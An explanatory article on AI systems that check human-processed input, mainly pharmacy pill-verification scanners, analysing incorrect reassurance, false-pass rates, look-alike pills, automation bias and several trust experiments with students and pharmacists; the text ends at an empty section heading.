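# Who Supplies the Input: AI Checks on Human-Processed Information and How Human Errors Pass Through Them

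## Two sources of input: raw information and a person's work

An AI check uses an artificial intelligence system to find errors in work that a person has done or is doing. A pharmacy might use one to look for wrong pills in filled bottles, and a hospital might use one to look for dangerous entries in electronic prescriptions. How much a check can catch depends on the system's accuracy and on where its input comes from. Some systems work from raw information, which is evidence about a case that no person has yet interpreted, selected from or acted on. Others work from human-processed input, which a person has produced, selected, recorded or interpreted. A mammogram is close to raw information, while a doctor's note about it is human-processed input, as is a bottle of pills that a pharmacist has just filled. The difference matters because a mistake in the person's work can become part of the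 AI system's input.

### The pharmacist's bottle

In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction with a story about a pharmacist named Sarah. Sarah has an order for medication X, but in a lapse she fills the bottle with medication Z, believing it to be X. Her pharmacy has recently introduced a computer vision system that checks each filled bottle before it goes out by scanning it and identifying the pills inside. The system misidentifies these pills too. If it identifies them as medication Y, which doesn't match the order, it raises a red flag and Sarah has a reason to look again. If it identifies them as X, she gets a green light. Kim and colleagues call the red-flag outcome "simply incorrect" and the green-light outcome "incorrect reassurance".

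The abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* lists five combinations of what is in the bottle and what the system identifies. With an order for X, they work out like this:

| Pills in the bottle | AI's identification | Signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Green | Correct approval |
| X | Y | Red | False alarm |
| Z | Z | Red | Error caught |
| Z | Y | Red | Simply incorrect |
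| Z | X | Green | Incorrect reassurance |

In the "simply incorrect" row, the system is as wrong about the pills as it is in the row below, yet Sarah gets a warning that she needs. Many studies of alarms would not count this as a failure. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) scored a pill-checking AI only on whether it accepted or rejected the bottle. On that scoring, mistaking Z for Y is a hit, because the AI rejected a wrong drug, while mistaking Z for X is a miss. Misses are the more serious error here because they could let a dispensing error through, whereas a false alarm may cause a minor disruption. Kim, Chen and colleagues were also concerned that the green light reassures Sarah that she was right. In their laboratory version of the task, participants ended on the wrong answer far more often after incorrect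 reassurance than after a simply incorrect reading.

The story is based on a real system. In *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, Lester, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise a medication from a top-down photograph of the inside of a filled bottle. A robot at a mail-order pharmacy, not a person like Sarah, had counted out the pills in the photographs. The study therefore measured how well a model can recognise pills, not how people behave when the model checks a bottle they filled.

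### The contrast with combat identification

A combat identification aid helps a soldier tell friend from enemy. Like the pill scanner, it is a decision aid, a system that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Kim, Chen and colleagues used it as their contrast case. The aid scans the environment, identifies a threat and makes a recommendation, and the soldier can look at the same environment. In their words, the human and the automation "have access to the same raw materials".

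One of the two studies they cited for this, *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), is a drone surveillance experiment. Participants kept a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in sets of four photographs from the drones. An automated detector gave the alert "Danger" when it recognised a threat. Participants could follow the alert without checking it, or switch displays and inspect the photographs, which their own errors did not change.

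By contrast, when Sarah mistakenly puts Z in the bottle, she changes the picture that the scanner will analyse. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore described the scanner's input as human-processed data. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier research on trust in automation had primarily studied aids that make predictions from raw information. They supported this claim with two examples rather than a systematic count, so it needs checking against the wider literature.

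False agreement also happens outside the pharmacy. A soldier and an aid can both mistake the same friend for an enemy, and then the aid's error will confirm the soldier's. In the pharmacy, though, the person's error affects the AI system's input.

The combat example is also not a clear case of raw input. In one infantry design, the soldier has an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on the helmet, so soldiers' devices can query each other. Du and colleagues describe an experiment with a combat identification aid whose "friendly" identifications were always correct, while "unknown" could mean friendly, hostile or neutral. An aid that queries transponders faces the same scene as the soldier but picks up a different signal. But the soldier presumably has to point the rifle at somebody first, which selects the person the aid checks. So it is better to think in terms of input dependence,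 the degree to which an AI system's output on a case rests on what a person supplied. It is low for the rifle-mounted aid, higher for the pill scanner, and higher still for a system that receives only what somebody typed.

### Four arrangements

"Human-processed" covers both a filled bottle and a typed note, and different mistakes go unnoticed in each. Separating four arrangements helps show which human errors a check could catch. This division is only for clarity and is not an established classification.

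In the simplest arrangement, the AI system reads the same raw evidence as the person. It could in principle detect errors of perception and judgement, such as a tumour that a radiologist overlooked or took for harmless tissue, because the radiologist's mistake doesn't alter the image. But if the image is poor or belongs to another patient, the person and the system both start from the same faulty evidence.

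AI-supported mammography, in which the AI works from images, is an example. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly allocated about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. These are good results for the AI system, but they do not show whether raw input makes for a better check than human-processed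 input, because the trial compared reading with and without AI and never varied the source of the input.

People and AI software can examine the same evidence without judging it independently. A radiologist who has already seen the software's marks on an image is influenced by them when judging it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts the Swedish trial, in which the radiologists had the software's support, with an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which they did not see its results. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent third reader, and an examination above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if the radiologists had not selected it.

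In another arrangement, the AI system inspects a person's finished product with its own sensor, as the pill scanner does. Here the system could detect slips of execution, such as the wrong drug, or the wrong strength if the tablets look different. The camera records the pills themselves, so Sarah's error is visible in the input even if she believes the bottle holds X.

Barcode scanning, an older safeguard, can miss mistakes made after the scan. Lester and colleagues describe staff who scan the barcodes on the prescription label and the stock bottle, then count out and label the wrong medication anyway. A photograph of the filled bottle is taken after the counting, so it shows the result. But the check compares that photograph with the order. If a doctor prescribed the wrong drug, or someone at the pharmacy entered the prescription incorrectly, a bottle that matches the order will pass. The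 check will also miss errors outside the picture, such as wrong directions on the label.

Many checks read only a person's record of the case. Software that issues alerts while a doctor enters a prescription is close to this type, because it works from the entry and whatever else is on file. Such a system could detect errors that leave a trace in the record, such as a dose far outside the normal range, two drugs that interact badly, or an entry that contradicts an earlier one. It will miss a plausible falsehood. Suppose a nurse weighs a patient at 58 kilograms and types 85. A dose suited to 85 kilograms then looks right, and unless an older weight is on file, nothing in the record reveals the mistake. Sarah's wrong pills can at least be seen, but here the typed 85 has replaced the evidence. Omissions are just as hard to catch, because the system has no access to a symptom the doctor never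 wrote down.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI receives both the evidence and the person's conclusion. A doctor might give a language model, a system that produces text in response to text, a patient's test results and a proposed diagnosis, and ask whether the diagnosis is right. In principle, the model could detect everything it could from the evidence alone. It could also catch a mismatch between the two, such as a report that names the left lung when the scan shows a shadow on the right. However, the person's conclusion may bias the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines a closely related problem, in which language models audit software for security flaws with the help of a static-analysis tool, a program that inspects code without running it. The conclusion there comes from a program rather than a person, but in both cases the model may accept a conclusion that it could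 have checked.

A single system can fall under two of these descriptions at once, because whether an input counts as raw depends on whose errors the check is supposed to find. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed pharmacists did a simulated verification task in which they compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug and accepted or rejected the fill. The AI also worked from a photograph of the filled medication. It therefore gives the verifying pharmacist a second reading of the same evidence, and the pharmacist's misjudgement doesn't change the photograph. The AI also checks the finished work of whoever filled the bottle, and that person's mistake is in the photograph.

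### Trust, reliance and automation bias

A system's ability to detect errors helps little if the person ignores a correct warning or accepts a false approval. Researchers describe these responses with a few terms that people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

The researchers Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes this definition as the most commonly accepted. Kim and colleagues adopted it in 2023 and measured trust by asking participants to rate it after every trial.

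Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Trust and reliance can differ, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Sarah's case also shows why reliance is awkward to measure. If she keeps the wrong bottle after a green light, she has accepted incorrect advice without changing her mind, so a researcher who counted only the times people switched to the AI's answer would miss her over-reliance.

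Some human factors researchers use "reliance" more narrowly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) follows them in using "compliance" for a person's response to an alarm and "reliance" for the response to the system's silence, which means that all is well. In these terms, Sarah complies with a red flag and relies on a green light. Different factors affect the two, so a pharmacist who takes every alarm seriously may still be careless about approvals, or the reverse.

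Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it properly against other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces commission errors, when people follow a wrong instruction, and omission errors, when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

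*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in an experiment with prescription alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group without software. The last figure is troubling for AI checks because the participants would have done better without one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is also what a green light indicates to a pharmacist about a bottle.

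## How an AI check on a person's finished work succeeds and fails

In an AI pill check, a person fills a bottle from an order for drug X, the AI system identifies the pills in a photograph, and software compares that identification with the order. Sarah's green light or red flag comes from this comparison, so some AI errors do far more damage than others.

The AI usually identifies a medicine more specifically than by name. Lester and colleagues trained their model to predict nine digits of the National Drug Code, a US product number that reflects ingredient, strength, dosage form and manufacturer, so two strengths of one medicine count as different products. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype that compared the predicted product with the ordered one on four features: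 colour, shape, score (the groove for splitting a tablet) and imprint (the letters or numbers on its surface). The prototype marked each feature with a green check or a red X.

### Why there are five patterns

There are five possible patterns. The AI can read a correct fill correctly or misread it, and it can read a wrong fill correctly, misread it as the ordered drug, or misread it as some other drug. The two ways of misreading a wrong fill lead to opposite signals.

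Suppose the pharmacy stocks 100 drugs. The AI can misread a bottle of Z as any of 99 other drugs, and 98 of those misreadings still raise a flag. Only misreading it as X gives incorrect reassurance. Sarah may still dismiss a flag that names medication Y if she can see that the bottle doesn't contain Y. When the fill is right, every misreading causes a false alarm, because only X matches the order.

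An AI system that outputs only "match" or "no match" can make just one kind of error on a wrong fill, which is to output "match". In signal detection theory, a standard way to score alarms, this error is called a miss.

### Counting the false passes

The number of wrong bottles that get a green light depends on three quantities:

**Expected false passes = fills × human error rate × probability that the AI reads the wrong drug as the ordered one**

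A hypothetical pharmacy stocks 100 drugs and fills 1,000,000 bottles. Staff put the wrong drug in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 bottles. The AI identifies 95% of bottles correctly, and its errors are spread evenly across the 99 other drugs. The chance that it reads a wrong drug as the ordered one is then 5% divided by 99, or about 0.05%. At that rate, the AI would pass about 0.5 wrong bottles per million filled, or one in every two million.

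| Fill | AI's reading | Signal | Expected bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Green: correct approval | 949,050 |
| Right | Wrong | Red: false alarm | 49,950 |
| Wrong | Right | Red: error caught | 950 |
| Wrong | Some third drug | Red: simply incorrect | 49.5 |
| Wrong | The ordered drug | Green: incorrect reassurance | 0.5 |

A two-outcome check with the same 5% error rate would pass 50 of the 1,000 wrong bottles, because every error it makes on a wrong bottle lets that bottle through.

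The human error rate in the example is realistic for at least one hospital. Takase, Masumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems*, counted dispensing errors at a hospital in Kobe, Japan, before and after it introduced robots. In the six months before the robots arrived, pharmacists picked medicines by hand for 158,548 medication orders. The hospital recorded 84 wrong strengths, 43 wrong drugs and 18 wrong dosage forms, together 0.09% of orders. It also recorded 182 wrong quantities, which a check that only identifies pills would miss.

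Other studies report higher error rates. Lester and colleagues cite a study of US community pharmacies that found wrong drugs, wrong strengths and labelling errors in 0.25% of prescriptions. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* cites a meta-analysis of 62 studies with an overall rate of 1.6% and a range from 0 to 33%. Much of that variation arises because some researchers count errors per patient and others per dose or per item. False passes rise in proportion to the human error rate, so at 1.6% every false-pass figure in the example would be 16 times larger.

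### Look-alike pills

In practice, AI errors cluster on pills that look alike, rather than falling evenly across the other drugs as the example assumes. Lester and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 99.1% on 65,274 test photographs of 345 products, with 571 errors. The researchers set aside 35 of the errors because the photographs showed an empty bottle or something other than a view into a bottle. In 67% of the remaining 536 errors, the pill the model chose had the same colour and shape as the real one. The model never misidentified a triangular, hexagonal or trapezoid pill.

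The model confused some pairs of tablets especially often. Paroxetine 30 mg and 40 mg tablets from one manufacturer are both round and blue with an M on one side, and they differ in size and in whether the other side has N3 or N4. About 19% of the errors were between tablets like these, with the same manufacturer, colour and shape and a similar imprint, usually in different strengths of one ingredient. The model also confused two different drugs. It identified a 200 mg tablet of amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, as a 100 mg tablet of allopurinol, a gout drug, in 21 of 31 photographs. If a pharmacist filled an order for that allopurinol with that amiodarone, a check with this model would probably approve the bottle about two times in three.

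People also confuse similar products. Suppose all 1,000 wrong bottles in the example are swaps between look-alikes, and the AI reads the wrong drug as the ordered one 20% of the time. Then 200 wrong bottles get a green light, about 400 times as many as when the errors are spread evenly. The system's overall accuracy could still be 95%, because wrong fills are only one bottle in a thousand and hardly affect the average.

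Look-alikes dominate the total even when they are a minority of the wrong fills. If only 10% of the wrong bottles are look-alike swaps, they produce 20 false passes, while the other 90% produce fewer than one. The last term in the formula is really an average over pairs of drugs, and each pair counts according to how often people make that swap:

**Probability of a false match = sum over pairs of (share of wrong fills in which Z replaces X) × (probability that the AI reads Z as X)**

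An accuracy score doesn't give this number, because it measures how often the AI errs on the photographs in the test set, and those may not resemble the mistakes people make.

Lester and colleagues suspected that people also struggle with the pills that the model mixes up, but they couldn't test this because a robot had filled the bottles in their study. Records of human errors give some indirect support, since many involve different strengths of one medicine, which are often hard to tell apart on camera. In Kobe, wrong strengths outnumbered wrong drugs by about two to one. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* cites a Dutch study that linked nearly half of the IT-related pharmacy incidents it examined to confusion between strengths.

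But the same Dutch study linked a third of incidents to similar drug names. Takase and colleagues give the example of Norvasc and Nolvadex. A pharmacist can confuse these on a screen or a shelf even if the tablets look different, but the similar names would not cause an AI that sees only the tablets to make the same mistake. For such errors, the even-spread estimate may be close to the truth. A real pharmacy would therefore probably fall somewhere between the extremes of 0.5 and 200.

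The overlap also affects how reliable a green light is. Before the check, one bottle in 1,000 is wrong. If errors are evenly spread, about one approved bottle in 1.9 million is wrong. If all the wrong fills are look-alike swaps, the figure is about one in 4,700, but Sarah sees the same green light in both cases.

Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a similar problem, in which a worker combines her own evidence with an AI recommendation. Whether the AI helps depends on its accuracy, how much its evidence overlaps with hers, and how she combines the two. A worker who neglects the overlap gives too much weight to the AI's agreement with her. Distrust can partly offset this. In data on people working with language models, Bennouna found that they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Pharmacists might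 discount a green light in the same way, but the people in those data were not checking bottles they had filled themselves.

### The Swiss cheese model

Safety researchers often compare layered checks to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the psychologist James Reason's proposal that each barrier against harm has holes that open and close at random, and a hazard reaches the patient when the holes line up. Kim and colleagues used this model in 2023 to explain incorrect reassurance, with the person's wrong choice as the first hole and the AI's false confirmation as the second.

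If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, the chance of both occurring is the product of their probabilities. The figure of 0.5 false passes assumes this, multiplying 0.1% for the person by 0.05% for the AI. Look-alike pills break the assumption because the same resemblance misleads both. The two rates can still be multiplied, but the AI's must be its error rate on the swaps that people make, which may be hundreds of times higher than its rate on a random pair of pills.

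Reason's model can include shared causes of this kind. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* distinguishes active failures, which are errors or violations by frontline workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed technological design. Two pill strengths that differ by one small character fit the description of a latent failure well. Lester and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could vary the look of their pills more, which would help both the pharmacist and the model.

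A second check by a person can catch many of these errors. In Kobe, another pharmacist verified each hand-picked order, and pharmacists caught 83 of the 84 recorded wrong strengths and 39 of the 43 recorded wrong drugs before the medicine left the pharmacy. Those figures leave out errors that nobody noticed, and successive human checks can also depend on each other.

### Accuracy outside the test set

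Published accuracy figures for pill recognition vary widely. In *ePillID Dataset*, Usuyama, Larios Delgado and colleagues (2020) built a public benchmark of 4,902 pill types, most with a single reference photograph per side. Their best model ranked the right pill first about 92% of the time with photographs of both sides, while the best figure with only one side was about 76%. The four models they compared most closely all failed on a pair of pills whose imprints differed by one character.

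More recently, in *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026) reviewed 91 studies. One system was 98.8% accurate on 10 types of pill, another was 88.8% accurate on 102 types, and a third ranked the right drug first out of 612 in 82.1% of cases. They caution against ranking the systems by these numbers, since the photographs, drugs and scoring methods all differ.

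The same review shows how much performance can drop in a new setting. One system, built with Microsoft's Azure Custom Vision, was designed to recognise 30 medicines. In its main evaluation, 98.7% of its identifications were right (precision), and it correctly found 95.1% of the pills present (recall). In an external clinical evaluation, precision fell to 83.1% and recall to 71.4%. Lester and colleagues had warned that their own model might have a similar problem, because all of their photographs came from one machine. About 8% of their model's errors involved photographs with an unusual background, compared with 0.4% of a sample it had read correctly.

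A model of this kind can also only pick from a fixed list of answers. Lester and colleagues' model picks the most probable of 345 products, so if someone fills a bottle with a product that isn't on the list, the model will still pick one that is. It will probably pick a product that looks similar, and if that is the ordered drug, the bottle passes the check. Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan found that few studies had tested systems on medicines that were not in the training data.

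### False alarms and attention

In the worked example, the AI produces many false alarms and few false passes. It misreads 5% of the 999,000 right fills, which produces 49,950 false alarms, and it flags nearly all of the 1,000 wrong fills. Only about 2% of the roughly 50,950 flags are therefore correct. If all the wrong fills are look-alikes, the share falls to about 1.6%, because the check catches only 800 of them.

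At the Kobe hospital, which handled about 860 medication orders a day, a check like this would raise about 43 false alarms a day, while staff made fewer than one error a day that it could catch. A pharmacist who dismissed every flag would be right 98% of the time but would let through every error the check had flagged.

Better accuracy helps only up to a point. With the 99.1% that Lester and colleagues reported, the check would raise about 9,000 false alarms, and one flag in ten would be right. The problem comes from how rare human errors are, and it affects other checks too. The University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* describes a camera system that watches clinicians draw up drugs and looks for swapped vials. It detected 99.6% of the swaps and correctly cleared 98.8% of the other cases. If one transfer in 1,000 involved a swap, even this system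 would raise about 12 false alarms for every real error. The share of correct flags rises where people make more errors. At an error rate of 1.6%, about a quarter of the pill check's flags would be right.

False alarms take up pharmacists' time and attention. Tsai and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists, who each checked 100 fills with AI help and 100 without. The pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) at the AI's displays, but they looked at the photograph of the fill no less often. When the AI's advice was wrong, they spent longer on the original images. This extra scrutiny is useful when the bottle is wrong, but after a false alarm it goes to a correctly filled bottle. In their 2026 experiment on the timing of AI advice, Kim and colleagues add that frequent false alerts may make pharmacists too sceptical of the AI,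 which would undermine its safety benefit.

That experiment can't show how pharmacists behave when nearly all flags are false. In each block of 100 trials, Kim and colleagues included 19 wrong fills that the AI recognised correctly and 16 right fills that it misread, so more than half of the flags were right, compared with 2% in the worked example. They had good reason to include so many errors, because at natural rates a pharmacist would almost never see a wrong fill in 100 trials. Field data would help, but they are scarce. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* describes a pilot of another wearable device in eight surgical sessions, but the pilot did not measure the device's false-positive rate or alarm fatigue.

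Designers can make a check more cautious by having it also flag any bottle that the model identifies with less than 90% confidence. This might stop some false passes, but it would add many more unnecessary checks. In Lester and colleagues' test set, the rule would have flagged 2,472 photographs, or 3.8% of the total. The model made only 571 errors altogether, so it had identified at least three-quarters of those photographs correctly.

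Designers could also cut false alarms by letting the AI use the prescription when it identifies the pills. *Image-based Contextual Pill Recognition with Medical Knowledge Graph Assistance* (2022) uses this kind of context to recognise the pills in a picture of a patient's intake. This makes sense for identifying what a patient is about to take, but it is risky in a check on a pharmacist. Suppose the system is given an order for drug X, and 999 in 1,000 bottles match their orders. Even if the photograph alone favours Z, a look-alike drug, by four to one, the odds are still about 250 to one that the bottle holds X. A system that always names the most probable drug would therefore report X. It would raise very few false alarms and have excellent overall accuracy, but it would approve almost every look-alike swap.

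## Experiments in which an AI wrongly confirms a person's mistake

When an AI wrongly confirms a person's mistake, it adds harm only if the person would otherwise have gone back and found the mistake. The AI's accuracy doesn't show how often people would do that, so researchers have to observe people using the system. Kim and colleagues did this in 2023, using students instead of pharmacists and pictures of three-dimensional objects instead of pills.

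### The mental rotation experiment

Thirty-five university students each completed 60 trials. In each trial they saw a reference object and five other pictures, and they had 15 seconds to pick the one that showed the same object from a different angle. Two of the wrong options were mirror images of the reference, and the other two showed different objects. The students then rated their confidence in their choice.

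Next, an AI identified the object in the picture the student had picked. Its input was the student's choice, just as the scanner's input is the bottle that Sarah filled. After seeing the AI's answer, the student had 10 seconds to click "I was right" or "I was wrong". The first choice and the final one each earned two points if right and lost two if wrong, and the points counted towards a cash bonus. A feedback page then showed the correct answer, and the student rated their trust in the AI.

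Kim and colleagues set the AI's behaviour in advance. The AI identified the chosen object correctly in 70% of trials and wrongly in 20%. In the remaining 10%, it reported the reference object, whatever the student had picked. This was a correct confirmation if the student had picked correctly and incorrect reassurance otherwise.

The main comparison is between two situations in which both the student's first answer and the AI's reading were wrong:

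| Average result | Simply incorrect | Incorrect reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time taken for the final answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Change in trust rating | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Confidence in the first answer (out of 100) | 42.6 | 52.0 |

The correct final response in both columns was "I was wrong", which random guessing would produce half the time. After incorrect reassurance, students gave that response less than a quarter of the time and otherwise kept their wrong answer. They also decided about a second and a half faster.

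The students' score of 24.2% was well below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so something was drawing them towards the wrong button. Possible causes include the AI's confirmation and the students' attachment to their own first answer. Kim and colleagues included no trials without an AI reading, so their experiment doesn't show how many students would have kept a wrong answer unaided.

The comparison between the columns is more informative, because students had already given a first answer in both. A student who never changed an answer would score 0% in each column. One who always followed the AI would score 100% after a simply incorrect reading and 0% after incorrect reassurance. The actual scores fall between these extremes, which suggests that the AI strongly influenced students but they didn't follow it blindly.

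Following the AI was also a reasonable policy. If students picked correctly in two trials out of three, about 94% of the AI's confirmations would be correct, and the false ones would look the same as the correct ones.

### How reliable the comparison is

Incorrect reassurance occurred only when a student made a mistake, so Kim and colleagues could not decide in advance which students would experience it. About six of each student's 60 trials could produce it. Four of the 35 students never experienced it, roughly the number expected if students experienced it twice on average. Many of the individual scores behind the 24.2% must therefore rest on one, two or three trials. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

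This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because both columns contain only trials with a wrong first answer, and the experiment's software determined which AI reading came next. But the four students who never received incorrect reassurance appear only in the "simply incorrect" column, and they may have been better than average at the task. In the incorrect reassurance trials, students were also more confident in their wrong answers before they saw the AI's reading. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .074), but if it was real, some of the gap in final answers arose because students were more confident to begin with.

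Kim and colleagues describe a repeated-measures analysis, which compares each student with themselves. But the degrees of freedom they report (1 and 64) fit a test that treats the 35 scores in one column and the 31 in the other as coming from different people. This probably doesn't change the main conclusion, because even on that test, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about 23 to 54 percentage points.

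The results for trust contain a discrepancy too. In the text, Kim and colleagues give the difference between the two cases as 8.98 points, but the averages in their table differ by 6.2. The smaller number is probably right, because recalculating the F statistic from the table's averages and standard deviations gives about 8.5, close to the reported 8.57. A difference of 8.98 points would have given about 18.

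### Trust ratings and outcome bias

The students rated their trust after the feedback page had revealed the correct answer, so the seven-point fall in trust does not necessarily show that people become wary when an AI falsely reassures them. By then, most of those who had received incorrect reassurance knew they had been wrong twice and had lost four points. After a simply incorrect reading, most students had corrected their mistake and broken even.

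Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than how sound it was at the time. The AI misidentified the picture in both cases, but trust fell further in the case that usually ended worse. They add in their abstract that within each of the five patterns of human and AI performance, students lost more trust when their final answer was wrong.

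"Bias" may be too harsh a word for this, because a user may reasonably care more about errors that lead to a bad result. A pharmacy choosing between two pill checkers, for example, would want to penalise false approvals more than harmless misreadings. The word does fit if a trust rating is supposed to estimate how often the AI identifies objects correctly, since both cases contain one misidentification.

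For a working pharmacist, the timing of the rating matters more. Sarah has no feedback page, so unless a colleague or the patient notices the wrong pills, a false green light looks to her like a correct one. She then has no reason to trust the system less, and may even trust it more. The experiment measured how people react when they discover a false confirmation, so it can't show how an undiscovered one affects their trust.

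### AI errors that prompt a useful recheck

Students corrected their mistake more often than not after a simply incorrect reading, even though the AI had misidentified the picture. Kim, Lester and Yang (2025) examined this effect more closely in *Beyond Binary Decisions*. A summary of the same name by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, gives the paper's main findings without figures. When participants' first answers were wrong, they did about as well after a simply incorrect reading as after a correct one, because both prompted them to reconsider. Incorrect reassurance again led to the worst performance, the largest fall in trust and quicker wrong decisions.

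OwnYourAI goes further and suggests that simply incorrect readings can "paradoxically enhance" the reliability of people and AI working together. This overstates the benefit, because a correct reading would have raised the same warning. The same kind of error also causes false alarms when the person is right, and in the 2023 experiment those false alarms caused the second-largest fall in trust, after incorrect reassurance.

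It is also unclear whether *Beyond Binary Decisions* is new evidence. Its participants went through the same steps as the 35 students, from the first selection and confidence rating to the feedback and trust rating. OwnYourAI doesn't give the number of participants, so the later paper may be a fuller analysis of the same data. It is safer to count the two papers as one experiment.

### Pharmacists checking filled bottles

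The same research group also tested professionals. Between January and May 2023, 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images. Tsai and colleagues tracked their eye movements, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reported their decisions, and Kim and colleagues reported their trust ratings. Because the three papers describe the same 30 people, they can't confirm each other's findings as studies of separate samples could.

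In the trials with AI advice, half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's checks and crosses for each pill feature, and the other half also saw a plot of the model's uncertainty. The model analysed each photograph 50 times with some of its internal connections randomly switched off, and the plot showed how much the 50 probabilities varied. A single green bar meant the model was consistently confident, while a wide spread of colours meant it wasn't.

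Of the 100 bottles that each pharmacist checked with AI advice, 24 contained the wrong drug. The AI flagged 22 of these and approved two. Three of the 22 flags were correct but came from simply incorrect readings. Lester and colleagues counted these three with the AI's other correct advice, so their results don't show whether pharmacists respond differently to such readings.

The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

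| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI without uncertainty plot | AI with uncertainty plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI flags it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI flags it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The "No AI" column repeats the same two figures because, without advice, the cases differ only in whether the bottle is right or wrong. Those figures come from a different set of photographs, which may explain small differences from the other columns.

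Correct flags clearly helped pharmacists, but false alarms led them to reject more bottles that were fine. Across all trials, pharmacists decided correctly 91.3% of the time without AI, 94.2% with the simpler display and 93.1% with the uncertainty plot. These totals depend heavily on the mix of trials, in which nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong.

There is much less evidence on false approvals. Each pharmacist saw only two, so each group made 30 decisions. The 83.3% and 76.7% in the table represent 25 and 23 correct decisions. Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists against false approvals, but a difference of two decisions could easily arise by chance.

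Another reason to doubt that conclusion is that, according to Kim and colleagues' paper on trust, the plot showed high certainty when the AI approved a wrong drug, so it gave pharmacists no warning about those bottles. More plausibly, the plot made pharmacists more cautious in general, as Lester and colleagues also suggest. With the plot, they rejected 5.9% of the correct fills that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% without it. The difference is based on about 900 decisions in each group, and the additional rejections mean extra work for the pharmacy.

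### What the uncertainty display did to trust and attention

By the end of the session, pharmacists who had seen the plot trusted the AI more than those who had not, but the evidence is fairly weak. Kim and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, and obtained p = .04. A two-sided test would have given about .07, above the usual threshold of .05. Trust averaged over the whole session was 76.9 with the plot and 70.3 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

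Pharmacists who saw the plot also lost more trust after a false approval than those who did not, perhaps because the AI had looked confident and was wrong. Their trust fell even when the AI correctly flagged a wrong drug, whereas it rose among pharmacists without the plot. The plot showed a wide spread for 16 of those 22 correct flags, and pharmacists seem to have taken the uncertainty as a sign of a poor system, even though its advice was right. One said that the mixed colours made them "even less trusting of the AI tool".

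Eye tracking showed that pharmacists looked longer at the photograph of the fill when the AI's advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). In the set of trials that Lester and colleagues describe, the AI gave wrong advice on 18 bottles, and 16 of those cases were false alarms. The extra looking time therefore mostly reflects what pharmacists do when the AI objects to a correctly filled bottle, and is weak evidence that they look longer when it wrongly approves one.

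The last place pharmacists looked before deciding also changed. Without AI, they looked last at the photograph of the fill in 66% of trials and at the reference image in the rest. With the uncertainty plot, they looked last at the plot in 51% of trials and at the photograph in only 24%. Tsai and colleagues can't tell from this whether pharmacists based their decision on the plot or had already made up their minds.

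### When the AI silently agrees

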